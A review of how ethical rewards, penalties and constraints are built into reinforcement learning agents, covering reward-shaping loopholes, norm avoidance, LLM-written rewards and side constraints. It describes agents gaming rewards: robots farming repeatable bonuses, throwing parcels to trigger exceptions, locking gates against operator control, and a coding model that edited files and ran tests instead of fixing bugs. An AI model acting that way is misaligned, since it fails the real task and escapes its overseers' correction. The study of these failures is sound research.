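Language models can be trained on a moral reward with no separate task, as in the earlier work on repeated games. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to resolve dilemmas according to utilitarianism (choosing the best outcome), deontology (following the duties that apply) or virtue ethics (doing what a good person would do). The model earned 3 for choosing the option that the target theory favours, −1 for choosing the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. Using words typical of the theory earned up to 2 more.

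An and Du chose dilemmas from an existing dataset on which human annotators had disagreed. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide which option each theory favours. They trained each version of the model on 119 dilemmas, then tested it on 50 new ones with instructions that mentioned no theory.

The alignment score divides a total of 1 among the three theories according to how often the model's choices agree with each. On the test dilemmas, training for utilitarianism raised its score from 0.207 to a peak of 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to a peak of 0.657. Training for virtue ethics never raised its score above the initial 0.586. The deontology score peaked halfway through training and then declined, so a designer who could not consult the test results might well end up with a worse model.

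The score also exaggerates differences between the theories. It is a softmax, which divides each theory's rate of agreement by a number called the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the values to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, a score of 0.964 would mean that the model's rate of agreement with utilitarianism was only about 0.4 higher than with the other two theories.

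The improvement on new dilemmas suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers, though it learned each theory as Claude interpreted it. Because the experiment included no competing goal, it can't show whether the model would still choose the utilitarian option if doing so made it fail at a task.

### Comparing the results

The percentage reduction in violations is not enough to rank the methods, because similar reductions can leave one agent less harmful than random choice and another more harmful. In Jiminy Cricket, the reward term with the classifier cut immorality by 31%, and the agent ended up less harmful than random choice (2.15 against 2.75). In MACHIAVELLI, the harm penalty cut violations by 35%, but the agent was still slightly more harmful than random choice (105.7 against 100). Even this comparison is rough, because Jiminy Cricket weights violations by severity, with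 a murder adding 3 to the immorality score, while MACHIAVELLI's violation score counts them without weighting.

The ranking can also change with the measure. The human experts had by far the highest immorality in Jiminy Cricket, but they also finished the games. Their immorality per percentage point of progress was 0.14, compared with 0.85 for CALM and 0.52 for policy shaping with the classifier. The other studies measured disturbed wildlife, protective actions on a network and agreement with a moral theory, which share no common unit with these scores or with each other.

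Comparisons within a study are more informative. When the agent had both a task reward and an ethical term, the term usually reduced the violations the researchers had defined, and it lowered task performance only slightly when harmless alternatives were available. The largest networks are the main exception. As in the experiment with the in-game survey agent, the researchers did not ask the people affected whether they agreed with those definitions.

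The evidence doesn't show that policy shaping is generally better than a reward term. In Jiminy Cricket, the reward term was one-twentieth the size of policy shaping's correction to the Q-values. In the computer network experiments, the reward term lowered the task score less on the smallest network but was unreliable on the largest. A fairer test would try many sizes of both corrections and compare violations at the same task score, using agents capable enough to find violations that raise their score.

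## How can an agent collect the reward without doing what the norm asks?

An ethical term large enough to change the optimal policy may produce a policy the designer did not want. This happens most easily when the agent finds a bonus it can earn repeatedly.

### Bonuses that an agent can repeat

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to terms that are not potential-based. Forbes and colleagues recount one in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In another, an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, reported that the circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres and that their own reward function rewarded the agent for riding in them.

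Slides on the theorem of Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple example. A row of squares leads to a goal worth 100, every move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Each round trip therefore gives a net reward of 1, and an agent that keeps going back and forth forever can collect more than 100.

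An ethical bonus can have the same defect. Suppose that the courier earns 1 each time it stands a fallen dustbin upright, and that a bin is lying at its starting corner. The robot can stand the bin up, knock it over on the next move and stand it up again, so the bonus is available on every second move. The robot also faces a penalty of 2 for trespassing, which makes the street its best route, at 7.29. An endless cycle with the bin returns

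1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

An agent that stands the bin up once and then delivers the parcel gets a return of 1 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.56. With these numbers the shaping term works as intended, but only because discounting shrinks the later bonuses.

| Discount factor | Bonus | Help once, then deliver | Never stop "helping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 7.56 | 5.26 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.56 | 10.53 |
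| 0.95 | 1 | 9.15 | 10.26 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.61 | 50.25 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot stops delivering once the bonus exceeds about 1.54. A bonus of 1 also stops it from delivering if the door is nine or more moves away. A designer who tested only short deliveries could easily miss this.

Using potential differences as the shaping reward rules out such cycles. Without discounting, the shaping rewards must add up to zero around every cycle of states (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). With the courier's discount factor of 0.9, suppose an upright bin has a potential of 2 and a fallen one has a potential of 0. Standing the bin up earns 1.8, and knocking it over one move later gives a reward of −2, which is discounted to −1.8, so the two cancel. But such a term also gives the robot no lasting incentive to stand the bin up.

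A shaping term can look like a potential difference without being one. *OVRL-V2* (2023) examines an earlier reward for a robot that has to find a place and stop there, facing the right way. The robot was rewarded for each degree it turned towards the goal, but only within a certain radius. There was no penalty for turning away outside the radius, so the robot kept leaving and re-entering to collect more reward. A courier that earned points for slowing down inside a school zone, and lost none for speeding up outside it, could also collect points repeatedly by leaving and re-entering the zone.

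### What a one-time bonus costs

One fix is to give the bonus only once per run, which requires a memory state. The robot then has no reason to knock the bin over, but it also has no reason to help with a second bin that the wind has blown down, since stopping would lower the return from 7.29 to 6.56. In a simulated hunting task in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent with a one-time reward picked up the axe and then did nothing further. One-time rewards still had an advantage there, because agents with a distance-based reward got stuck in the corners of the grid.

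Capping the number of bonuses is a poor compromise. If each bonus is worth 2 and the cap is three bonuses, the robot stands the bin up, fakes two more rescues, and then delivers the parcel. Anyone who needs help later in the run gets none, because the robot has already collected all three bonuses.

A bonus that fades as a situation becomes familiar may never run out if the agent can keep finding new situations. Forbes and colleagues describe agents with a curiosity bonus that became "addicted" to a screen of random images because they could never predict the next one. A courier with a fading bonus could likewise keep earning it by looking for new things to knock over.

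It is better to penalise the robot for causing the need. If the bonus for standing a bin up is 2, a penalty of 1.8 for knocking it over cancels the gain from standing it up one move later. The robot still earns 2 for standing up a bin that the wind blew down. This works if the designer has anticipated the cycle, but the robot might instead leave a gate open so that a dog knocks the bin over.

### Making the norm inapplicable

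Penalties also have loopholes if the norm has exceptions. If the robot may enter the garden to fetch something that has fallen in, it can throw its parcel over the fence and go in after it without penalty.

| Policy | Return with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|
| Enter without an excuse | 7 |
| Take the street | 7.29 |
| Throw the parcel over the fence, then enter | 8.1 |

Raising the penalty to 2,000 lowers only the first of these returns, so the robot still throws the parcel.

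Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent collects the reward without doing what the norm requires. Alcaraz compares it to adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown in order to be allowed outside. In another example, a version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent has an incentive to seek out orange ones. Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance, in which the agent may still do its task perfectly well, from reward hacking, in which it scores well on a faulty reward but fails at the real task.

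The thesis makes the idea precise with two functions, each of which gives 0 or −1 for a move and a norm. C is −1 if the move does not comply with the norm. D is −1 if the norm is "defeated", meaning that an exception applies. The move is a violation if

V = min(0, C − D)

equals −1, which happens only when the move does not comply and no exception applies. A penalty based on V is therefore 0 for the robot that follows its parcel over the fence.

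For Alcaraz, a move that fails to comply with a defeated norm is norm avoidance unless the agent has an acceptable excuse. One excuse is that outside causes defeated the norm and no compliant path leads to the agent's goal. The other is that the agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and could not have reached that goal compliantly without defeating it. (As printed, the definition demands both excuses at once, but the thesis accepts one of them in its own test cases.)

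The agent learns a value Q_D for each action, which predicts whether the norm will be defeated later, to distinguish defeats it causes from those with outside causes. The agent is responsible for a defeat if another available action had a higher Q_D than the one it took. Throwing the parcel has a value of −1 and taking the street has 0, so the courier is responsible. If the wind had blown the parcel into the garden, every action would have a value of −1, and the courier would not be responsible.

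Alcaraz's learning rule passes the lowest of these values back along the path, rather than adding them up over time like ordinary Q-values. A defeated norm gives −1 on every step, so with a sum an agent would seem responsible merely for taking a longer route.

### Three ways to discourage norm avoidance

Alcaraz proposes three methods. They all rank the agent's aims in strict order and don't add them into a single reward.

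- Lex first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises the task reward.
- Lex-C adds two aims just above the task reward. The agent tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then to minimise non-compliance whoever defeated the norm.
- Lex-O is like Lex-C but excuses non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal.

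The thesis compares them with the policy that is optimal for the task reward alone, in six small worlds without chance.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Task reward alone | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked, and it is | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but a longer road is open | Take the longer road | No | No | Yes | Yes |
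| An agent may buy from the national grid only if it draws less than the optimal amount from a shared energy pool | Draw the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but drawing less lets it share energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves more passengers | Wait, then keep to the limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

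With the task reward alone, the tram in the fifth situation waits for more passengers until it is late enough to be allowed to speed. In three other situations, the policy breaks the norm. The table does not include an agent with a penalty for violations, which would have been a more useful comparison. Such a penalty could prevent the violations in those three situations, but it could not stop the tram from waiting until it is late, because speeding when late is not a violation.

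Lex-O's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Alcaraz designed both the methods and the cases. Some verdicts are also debatable. Alcaraz says that readers who don't think the agent should buy energy after sharing it may prefer Lex-C.

A more serious difficulty in the courier example is that asking the owner for consent and then entering returns 8.1, exactly as much as throwing the parcel. If the norm is "keep out" and consent is an exception, then a robot that asks is responsible for defeating the norm. With the street open, Lex would treat the two policies alike and send the robot by the street even after the owner had agreed. Writing the norm as "do not enter without consent" solves this, because entering with consent then complies. But the designer cannot tell from the calculation which exceptions to write into the norm this way. Alcaraz likewise doubts that computation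 can separate exceptions from the conditions of a duty without more expert knowledge.

The test of responsibility is also strict, because an agent is responsible if its action makes a defeat even slightly more likely than the alternatives would. A robot that took a windy street could therefore be responsible for losing its parcel over the fence. But the test would miss two couriers that threw each other's parcels, since an outside cause would have defeated the norm for each of them. Alcaraz leaves such collaboration for future work.

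A designer can use the same distinction in a reward term by recording in a memory state who put the parcel in the garden. If the penalty of 2 applies when the robot put it there, throwing the parcel returns 8.1 − 0.9 × 2 = 6.3, so the robot takes the street.

### Waiting and stopping early

An agent can also gain from the timing of its rewards, as the tram does from the timing of its actions. Suppose the robot receives the penalty for trespassing only when the owner reviews her camera. A penalty of 5 that comes ten moves after the robot enters is worth 1.74 at the starting corner, just above the 1.71 needed to deter it. If the penalty comes one move later, it is worth 1.57 and the robot trespasses. But the run ends at the door on the second move, so the robot never receives the penalty unless the designer applies it at the door.

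If an agent triggers the penalty itself, for instance by filing a report, it gains by delaying the report. In a task with no end, it can delay the report forever.

A penalty that builds up over time also stops when the run ends. Suppose the robot that has broken a flowerpot needs one move to tell the owner, and the designer subtracts 0.5 for every move that ends with her still uninformed. If the penalty continued forever, it would add up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and leaving without telling her would return 10 − 5 = 5. Telling her first returns 9. But the run ends at the door, so a robot that leaves without telling her loses only 0.5 and gets 9.5. To keep the full penalty, the designer has to subtract the remaining 4.5 when the robot reaches the door without having told her.

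Rewards for each step have the opposite effect and can favour longer runs, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the general rule that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all runs from a given state have the same length. Most tasks with a goal or a fatal mistake don't meet this condition. The reward for "never enter the garden" that kept the courier waiting on the pavement was an example.

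Knox also describes a test that designers can run without training an agent. They write down two runs that everybody would rank the same way, such as a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and a run in which the car stays parked, and check which has the higher return. If the car earns 1 for each of the four stretches of road it drives before the crash and loses 1 for crashing, the crash run scores 3 and the parked car scores 0. Knox and co-authors applied the test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave the crash the higher return. A designer could test an ethical term similarly, for example by comparing a courier that throws its parcel over the fence with one that takes the street.

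### Asking until the answer is yes

Consent gives the courier another opportunity to exploit timing. Suppose that the owner may refuse, that each request takes one move, and that each has the same chance p of a yes, however often the robot has asked. The value x of asking until she agrees satisfies

x = 0.9 [9p + (1 − p)x]

which gives x = 8.1p/(0.1 + 0.9p). If she agrees half the time, x is 7.36, slightly more than the 7.29 for the street, so the robot keeps asking. From the cul-de-sac where the street route takes eight moves and returns 4.78, the robot would keep asking an owner who agreed only one time in five, because x would be 5.79.

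A penalty for entering after a refusal, however large, would not stop the robot from asking repeatedly, since it enters only after a yes. The memory state would correctly record that the owner agreed, though few people would call it consent if she gave in at the fifth request. A penalty for each repeated request helps, but it has to exceed 0.04 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so the size needed depends on the map, as with any other ethical weight. The designer can remove the incentive completely by making a refusal final, but the owner then needs a way to tell the robot, unprompted, that she has changed her mind.

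### Reward functions written by language models

Designers increasingly use language models to write reward functions, and these functions have some of the same flaws as hand-written ones. Wang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward functions for agents trained with PPO. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high reward, but it completed the task only about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, the rewards for an endless series of such steps add up to 2, ten times the 0.2 that the paper gives as a typical bonus for picking up a key.

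Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was the language model misunderstanding the environment, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. To correct such faults, the researchers trained each agent briefly, gave the language model the results and a description of likely faults, and let it revise the reward function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

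| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

The improvement in the first two tasks is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the feedback. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt an equally full description of the environment and the likely faults, revision showed no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons (three language models on two tasks) after correction for multiple testing. On the lava task, agents did best without any generated reward.

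Language models can also exploit a faulty reward term. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model to fix software bugs. The real reward was so hard to earn that whole groups of attempts scored zero and gave the model nothing to learn from. The trainers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a list of changes. This restored a learning signal, but the model only edited more files and ran more tests, without fixing the bugs. An ethical term that rewarded a model for mentioning moral considerations could fail in the same way.

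Wang and colleagues warn of reward flooding when the average reward, including shaping, is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. This warning can raise false alarms. In a small test with three runs, removing it raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. The warning also depends on a measure of success separate from the reward. For the courier that keeps knocking over its bin, the number of deliveries is such a measure, because no parcel reaches the door. But the courier that throws parcels over the fence delivers every one and never incurs a penalty, so the warning would not flag it.

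## Is a penalty the same thing as a moral constraint?

In the courier's town, a robot that loses 20 points for trespassing takes the street, and so does a robot whose software removes "enter the garden" from its list of actions. The penalty is large enough to produce the same route as the ban here, but penalties and bans lead to different behaviour when the robot can prevent its own later violations, when it doesn't know whether an act is a violation, and when a violation lies far in the future.

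### Constraints and goals

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea of a side constraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He contrasted it with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations. He objected that this view could justify punishing an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise commit worse violations. On his view, rights limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. He left open whether one may violate a side constraint to avert a catastrophe.

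A common reply is that one can restate any moral theory as an instruction to maximise something, which philosophers call consequentialising. A ban on lying, for instance, becomes a requirement that each agent treat her own lies as infinitely bad, and the restated theory permits and forbids the same acts as the original. If this reply is correct, a designer who wants a side constraint only has to find the right reward function. Nozick anticipated the move and dismissed it as a gimmick.

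Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the reply goes too far, because if every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would have no content. He defines consequentialism precisely, starting from its commitment to maximising the good, and shows that several kinds of moral theory don't fit the definition. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, counts Brown among those who think that agent-neutral value, which is the same from everybody's point of view, cannot produce constraints on each agent's own acts, and proposes a "de se consequentialism" meant to show that it can. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that even deontology, the family of theories built on duties, has agent-neutral versions, and that deontologists and consequentialists need not reach different verdicts.

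A reward designer doesn't have to settle the dispute about neutral value, because a reward function can refer to one particular robot. If the designer penalizes a courier robot only for its own entries onto a lawn, the penalty gives it no reason to drive onto the lawn to stop two other couriers from entering.

Some moral theories hold that every option in a dilemma is wrong. A reward function can't represent this in a finite MDP, because there is always an optimal policy and so some option always counts as right. A reward function is also much more restricted than the value a consequentialiser can appeal to. It assigns finite numbers and stays the same from one step to the next, and the agent adds those numbers up with a discount.

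In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) cite results showing that, for some requirements in temporal logic, no reward on single steps ensures that every optimal policy complies. One could still give a high value to whole histories that satisfy the requirement and a low value to those that don't. But deciding which histories get the high value requires the logical formula, so the value adds nothing to the formula. Makarova and Abbas note this circularity in their own approach. It suggests that consequentialising a constraint may be possible in theory without giving a designer anything to program.

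### What a penalty lets the robot do

Suppose that two more parcels, each worth 10, are due on the robot's next two moves, and that the robot can reach their doors only across the garden. With a penalty of 5 per entry, both deliveries are worth making. But if the robot goes into the garden now and unbolts a side gate, it can make both deliveries on time without entering again. The two later entries would cost

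0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.55

and entering now costs 5, so the robot goes in and unbolts the gate. A robot under Nozick's constraint would stay out on all three moves and leave the parcels undelivered.

Some people who believe in moral constraints would not object to unbolting the gate. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) cites several philosophers who hold that a person should violate a few rights when this is necessary to avoid violating more later. A summed penalty fits their view fairly well. It does not fit another view the paper describes, that an agent should reduce its future violations only by permissible means.

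A penalty also differs from a moral constraint under uncertainty, because it makes the risk the robot imposes on the owner depend on the value of somebody else's parcel. Suppose the penalty is 20 but applies only if the owner objects, which the robot estimates has probability p. Entering is worth 9 − 20p and the street is worth 7.29, so the robot enters whenever p is below 8.55%. Even if it can spend one move asking her, it enters without asking when p is below about 4.9%. A conscientious person might also run a small risk of offending her, but if the parcel is worth 100, the gap between the routes is 17.1, and the robot enters unless the probability of an objection exceeds 85.5%.

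Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant violations, and a delay of ten moves cuts it to about 35% of its size. Suppose the robot gains 1 by making the neighbour a promise that it won't find worth keeping, and loses 2 when it breaks the promise ten moves later. When the robot is deciding whether to promise, that loss is discounted to only 0.70, so it makes the promise. It would also accept two violations seven or more moves away to avoid one now.

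Leaving the ethical score undiscounted, so that a broken promise counts in full whenever it happens, would make the case of the side gate worse. The total penalty for the two later entries would rise from 8.55 to 10, giving the robot even more reason to trespass now.

### Larger penalties and strict rankings

Raising the penalty does solve the side gate problem. The two parcels are worth 17.1 together, so with a penalty above 17.1 the robot doesn't enter now or later. It stays out because it can skip the deliveries.

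Suppose an operator is about to steer the robot across the lawn by remote control on each of its next two moves, and the robot can prevent this only by entering now and locking the gate from inside. If every entry carries a penalty of 5,000, the robot incurs a total penalty of 5,000 by entering now and 8,550 by staying out. Raising the penalty multiplies both totals by the same factor, so no penalty of any size makes the robot stay out.

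Very large penalties also magnify small risks. When a passing van had a 1% chance of pushing the robot onto the lawn, the robot never left its corner if the ethical weight was above 729. An infinite penalty is worse, because any chance of a violation then has an expected value of minus infinity, and the robot has no reason to prefer the street with the van to driving straight through the garden.

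A lexicographic ordering avoids infinite numbers by putting the minimization of expected violations strictly before the task reward. No parcel, however valuable, can then outweigh a trespass. But the robot still locks the gate from inside, because one violation now is fewer than 1.71 discounted violations later. It also refuses to leave its corner, because the street carries a 1% risk and waiting carries none. D'Alessandro argues more generally that nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such acts would leave an AI system unable to act at all.

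Knoks and Slavkovik raise a different objection to strict rankings. They discuss later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which the agent ranks several moral values in a fixed order. A fixed order cannot reflect that which value matters more can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The ranking also includes the agent's own task as a "value of achievement", which can rank above some of the moral values. The agent is then designed to sometimes put its task ahead of morality.

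### Rounding small risks to zero

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a lexicographic rule that tolerates small risks. The agent calculates the expected "deontic weight" of each act, a measure of how far the act upholds or violates the agent's duties. It rounds this figure to the nearest multiple of a number n, chosen to suit the context, and breaks ties by unrounded expected value.

Let a trespass have a weight of −1 and let n be 0.05. The street's 1% risk has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the street ties with waiting and the robot takes the street because its task reward is higher. Driving through the garden against the owner's known wishes still has a weight of −1. The table shows how likely an objection must be for the robot to stay out of the garden, assuming the street is free of risk.

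| Rule | Parcel worth 10 | Parcel worth 100 | Parcel worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 8.55% | 85.5% | It always enters |
| Penalty of 2,000 | 0.0855% | 0.855% | 8.55% |
| Violations ranked first | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk |
| Violations ranked first and rounded | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Only the rule with rounding both accepts some risk and keeps the limit fixed as the parcel's value rises.

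Barrington rounds expected weights rather than probabilities so that severity still counts. A tiny chance of killing a billion people has a much larger expected weight than the same chance of killing one. Rounding also keeps trivial differences in risk from deciding a dilemma. If two acts both carry a serious risk of killing, and one is very slightly riskier but would cure billions of headaches, their expected weights will almost certainly round to the same number, so the choice can be based on the headaches.

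Rounding small risks to zero has a weakness when an agent takes many of them. A courier that crosses a hundred gardens, each with a 2% chance of an objection, would commit two violations on average, even though the risk of each crossing rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks. The courier would then need a memory state that records the risks it has already taken.

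The rule can also require an act that would be wrong if the agent knew the relevant facts, whatever they were. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber with exactly one chamber loaded. If it is Chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it does no harm. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake, he ought to pull the trigger. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he ought not to, because he would either certainly kill her or frighten her for nothing.

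Ronnie therefore violates the Sure Thing Principle, which requires that if an act is right whether or not some fact holds, it is also right when one doesn't know whether the fact holds. Anyone who maximises expected value satisfies this principle, so Barrington concludes that we cannot represent an absolutist agent as maximising expected value. He argues that the pattern is reasonable by the absolutist's own standards, because only uncertainty removes the constraint while leaving the benefit possible.

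An ordinary penalty applies when the harm occurs, so its expected size rises in proportion to the probability of harm. Barrington suggests basing the reward on the risk the agent takes instead. In his example, a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, and the trainer punishes the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. In an MDP, this is still a reward for a state and an action, but it jumps when the risk crosses a threshold. For the courier, the designer might subtract 20 for entering whenever the chance of an objection is at least 2.5%, and nothing otherwise.

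Barrington says that an agent trained this way will learn that killing never maximises reward, whatever else is at stake. That is true only if the penalty exceeds the total reward available from the task. A penalty of 20 for taking the risk does not keep the courier out when the reward for delivering the parcel is 1,000, so the designer still has to find a large enough penalty.

### Penalties on the present act only

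Someone who wants to consequentialise Nozick's constraint can reply that each agent should care, at each moment, only about the violation she might commit then. The robot would then subtract a penalty for entering the garden now and ignore penalties for entering later. It would not lock the gate from inside, because doing so would incur a penalty of 5 without avoiding any penalty that it counts.

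In general, no fixed reward function can make a robot count a penalty only when it chooses the move that incurs it. An entry on the third move would need a penalty of 5 when the robot chooses its third move and no penalty when it chooses its first, but the Bellman equation carries the same penalty back to every earlier choice. Policy shaping can produce this behaviour because it subtracts the penalty only at the moment the robot chooses a move.

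Such a robot is short-sighted, though. At the depot, it enters the lane that leads only to the garden, and if a barrier locks behind it, it can only trespass or wait forever. Most people would blame it for entering the lane. D'Alessandro's description of an agent that reduces future violations only by permissible means suggests a better rule. The robot first excludes every action that is a violation now, then minimises its expected later violations, and considers the parcel last. It would avoid the lane and also refuse to lock the gate. But unless it treats small risks as zero, it would again stay at its corner because of the van.

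### Constrained MDPs

A designer can also leave the reward alone and state the limit separately. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes one standard way, the constrained MDP, which adds a function assigning a cost to each state and action, and a bound on the accumulated cost. In the thesis's main example, a robot carrying a package over a narrow bridge may push people into the water, and others may fall in and drown. Pushing a person in and letting a person drown each have a cost of 1, with separate bounds. Setting both bounds to 0 forbids both outcomes but may leave the robot with no permissible action in a dilemma. A bound of 0 for pushing and 1 for drowning gives priority to not causing harm directly.

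Lagrange multipliers are a common way to solve a constrained MDP. Write V(π) for the expected task return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and b for the bound. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

V(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. It raises λ while the policy's cost is above the bound and lowers λ while the cost is below it. To the agent, λ is simply an ethical weight. The method thus reintroduces a price for violations, but the algorithm finds the price and the designer chooses only the bound. If the company raises the parcel's value from 10 to 100, the multiplier can rise from 1.71 to 17.1 without anybody having to remember the garden.

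The guarantee applies only to the average cost across runs. With a cost of 1 for entering the garden and a bound of 0.2, the best policy enters the garden in one run out of five, for an average return of 7.63. The multiplier λ settles at 1.71, where both routes have the same penalized return, and the robot has to choose between them at random in that proportion. A robot that always took the better route would switch back and forth as λ moved above and below 1.71. With a bound of zero, the final policy never enters the garden, but an algorithm that starts with λ at zero lets the robot trespass until λ has risen far enough.

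Because a constrained MDP limits the total cost, it can require a violation. Suppose the limit is 1 and the operator is about to steer the robot across the lawn twice. If the robot stays out now, the discounted cost will be 1.71, so it has to enter now and lock the gate, which keeps the cost at 1.

The thesis also notes that a constraint of this kind cannot express a duty with no deadline. If people in the water cannot climb out but never drown, the robot has a duty to rescue them eventually, but no finite run violates that duty because the robot could always rescue them later.

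### Logical constraints on a policy

Makarova and Abbas set the limit with a logical formula instead of a cost. The formula can require, for example, that the robot have at least a 0.99 probability of staying out of the garden until it reaches the door. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it calculates how likely the robot is to satisfy the formula if it takes a given action once and then follows its current policy. It discards the actions that fall below the required probability and chooses the remaining action with the highest task value. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

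In the courier's town, the street with its 1% risk just meets the requirement, and the garden fails it whatever the parcel is worth. The formula doesn't count violations, so the robot cannot commit one to prevent two. But if the operator will steer the robot across the garden unless it enters first, every policy fails the formula, and the algorithm has no acceptable policy to start from. The same happens if the designer raises the required probability to 0.995. Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable.

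They claim that every policy along the way satisfies the formula and that the final one is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A local optimum can be poor. On a test problem with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best permitted policy had a value of 78.71. On a smaller problem with four states, it found the best policy. Occasional random choices help it escape local optima, but on a harder formula for the six-state problem, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs even with the best setting.

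The claim that every policy satisfies the formula also seems not to hold in every case, because the algorithm tests an action as if the robot would take it only once. Suppose the robot's reward includes 1.2 for each move outside the garden, which makes the street worth 11.42. Waiting one move and then taking the street is worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 11.42 = 11.48 and satisfies the norm, so the algorithm replaces "take the street" with "wait". But the robot follows the policy every time it is in that state, so it waits forever, never reaches the door, and violates the formula. The algorithm could prevent this by recalculating the probability for the whole new policy before accepting it.

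Both kinds of calculation need to know, or estimate well, how likely each action is to lead to each state.

### Filtering actions by reasons

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* proposes an agent that works out its duties before it acts. It stores ranked rules, each linking a fact to an obligation. The courier might have the rules "if the owner has refused, keep out" and "if a child is in the pond, go in and help", with the second ranked higher. At each move, the agent finds the rules whose conditions hold and drops any that a higher-ranked rule overrides. If an obligation is a constraint, a filter called a shield removes the actions that would violate it. If it is a goal, such as a rescue, the agent sets its delivery aside, and a separately trained component takes over.

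The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", which may be a group of people or, in the thesis's simulation, another program. When the judge reports that the agent overlooked a duty and gives the reason, the agent adds a rule and ranks it above the rules it had been following. A trainer therefore never has to assign a point value to a rescue.

The shield does not let the agent trespass to deliver more parcels. An obligation corresponds to a set of action sequences that fulfil it, so the shield can also block a first step, such as entering the locked lane, that leaves no acceptable sequence. This assumes that the agent detects the relevant facts, that the judge's feedback is sound, and that the shield can identify which actions fulfil a duty. The rules also take facts as input, not probabilities, so if there is an 8% chance that the owner objects, somebody has to decide whether that counts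 as an objection.

The agent's constraints are not absolute. If it ranks rescuing people above not pushing them into the water, it may push someone off a bridge to reach another person who is drowning. According to the thesis, morality may require this, but probably no one would call it safe.

### Are absolute limits wise?

Barrington defends absolute limits on grounds of safety, without assuming that absolutist moral theories are true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system has wrong goals that would lead it to kill millions of people, and a one in a million chance that we would actually want it to. If the system then proposes such an act, wrong goals are about 10,000 times more likely to be the explanation than a situation in which we would want the act. A ban will therefore almost always improve the system's behaviour.

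He adds three further arguments:

- A system that maximises welfare might replace humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. One could train it to believe that humans are more valuable, but a capable system would draw further conclusions from a false belief, some of them dangerous. A duty not to replace people needs no false belief.
- A learning agent has to try actions that may turn out badly. A ban keeps it from trying catastrophic ones, and costs little because they are hardly ever the best.
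- Designers have struggled to make a system that maximises value indifferent to whether people press its off switch. An absolutist system may prefer that they don't, provided that it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply.

Barrington concedes that a badly worded ban leaves loopholes. For example, a system forbidden to kill people might make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

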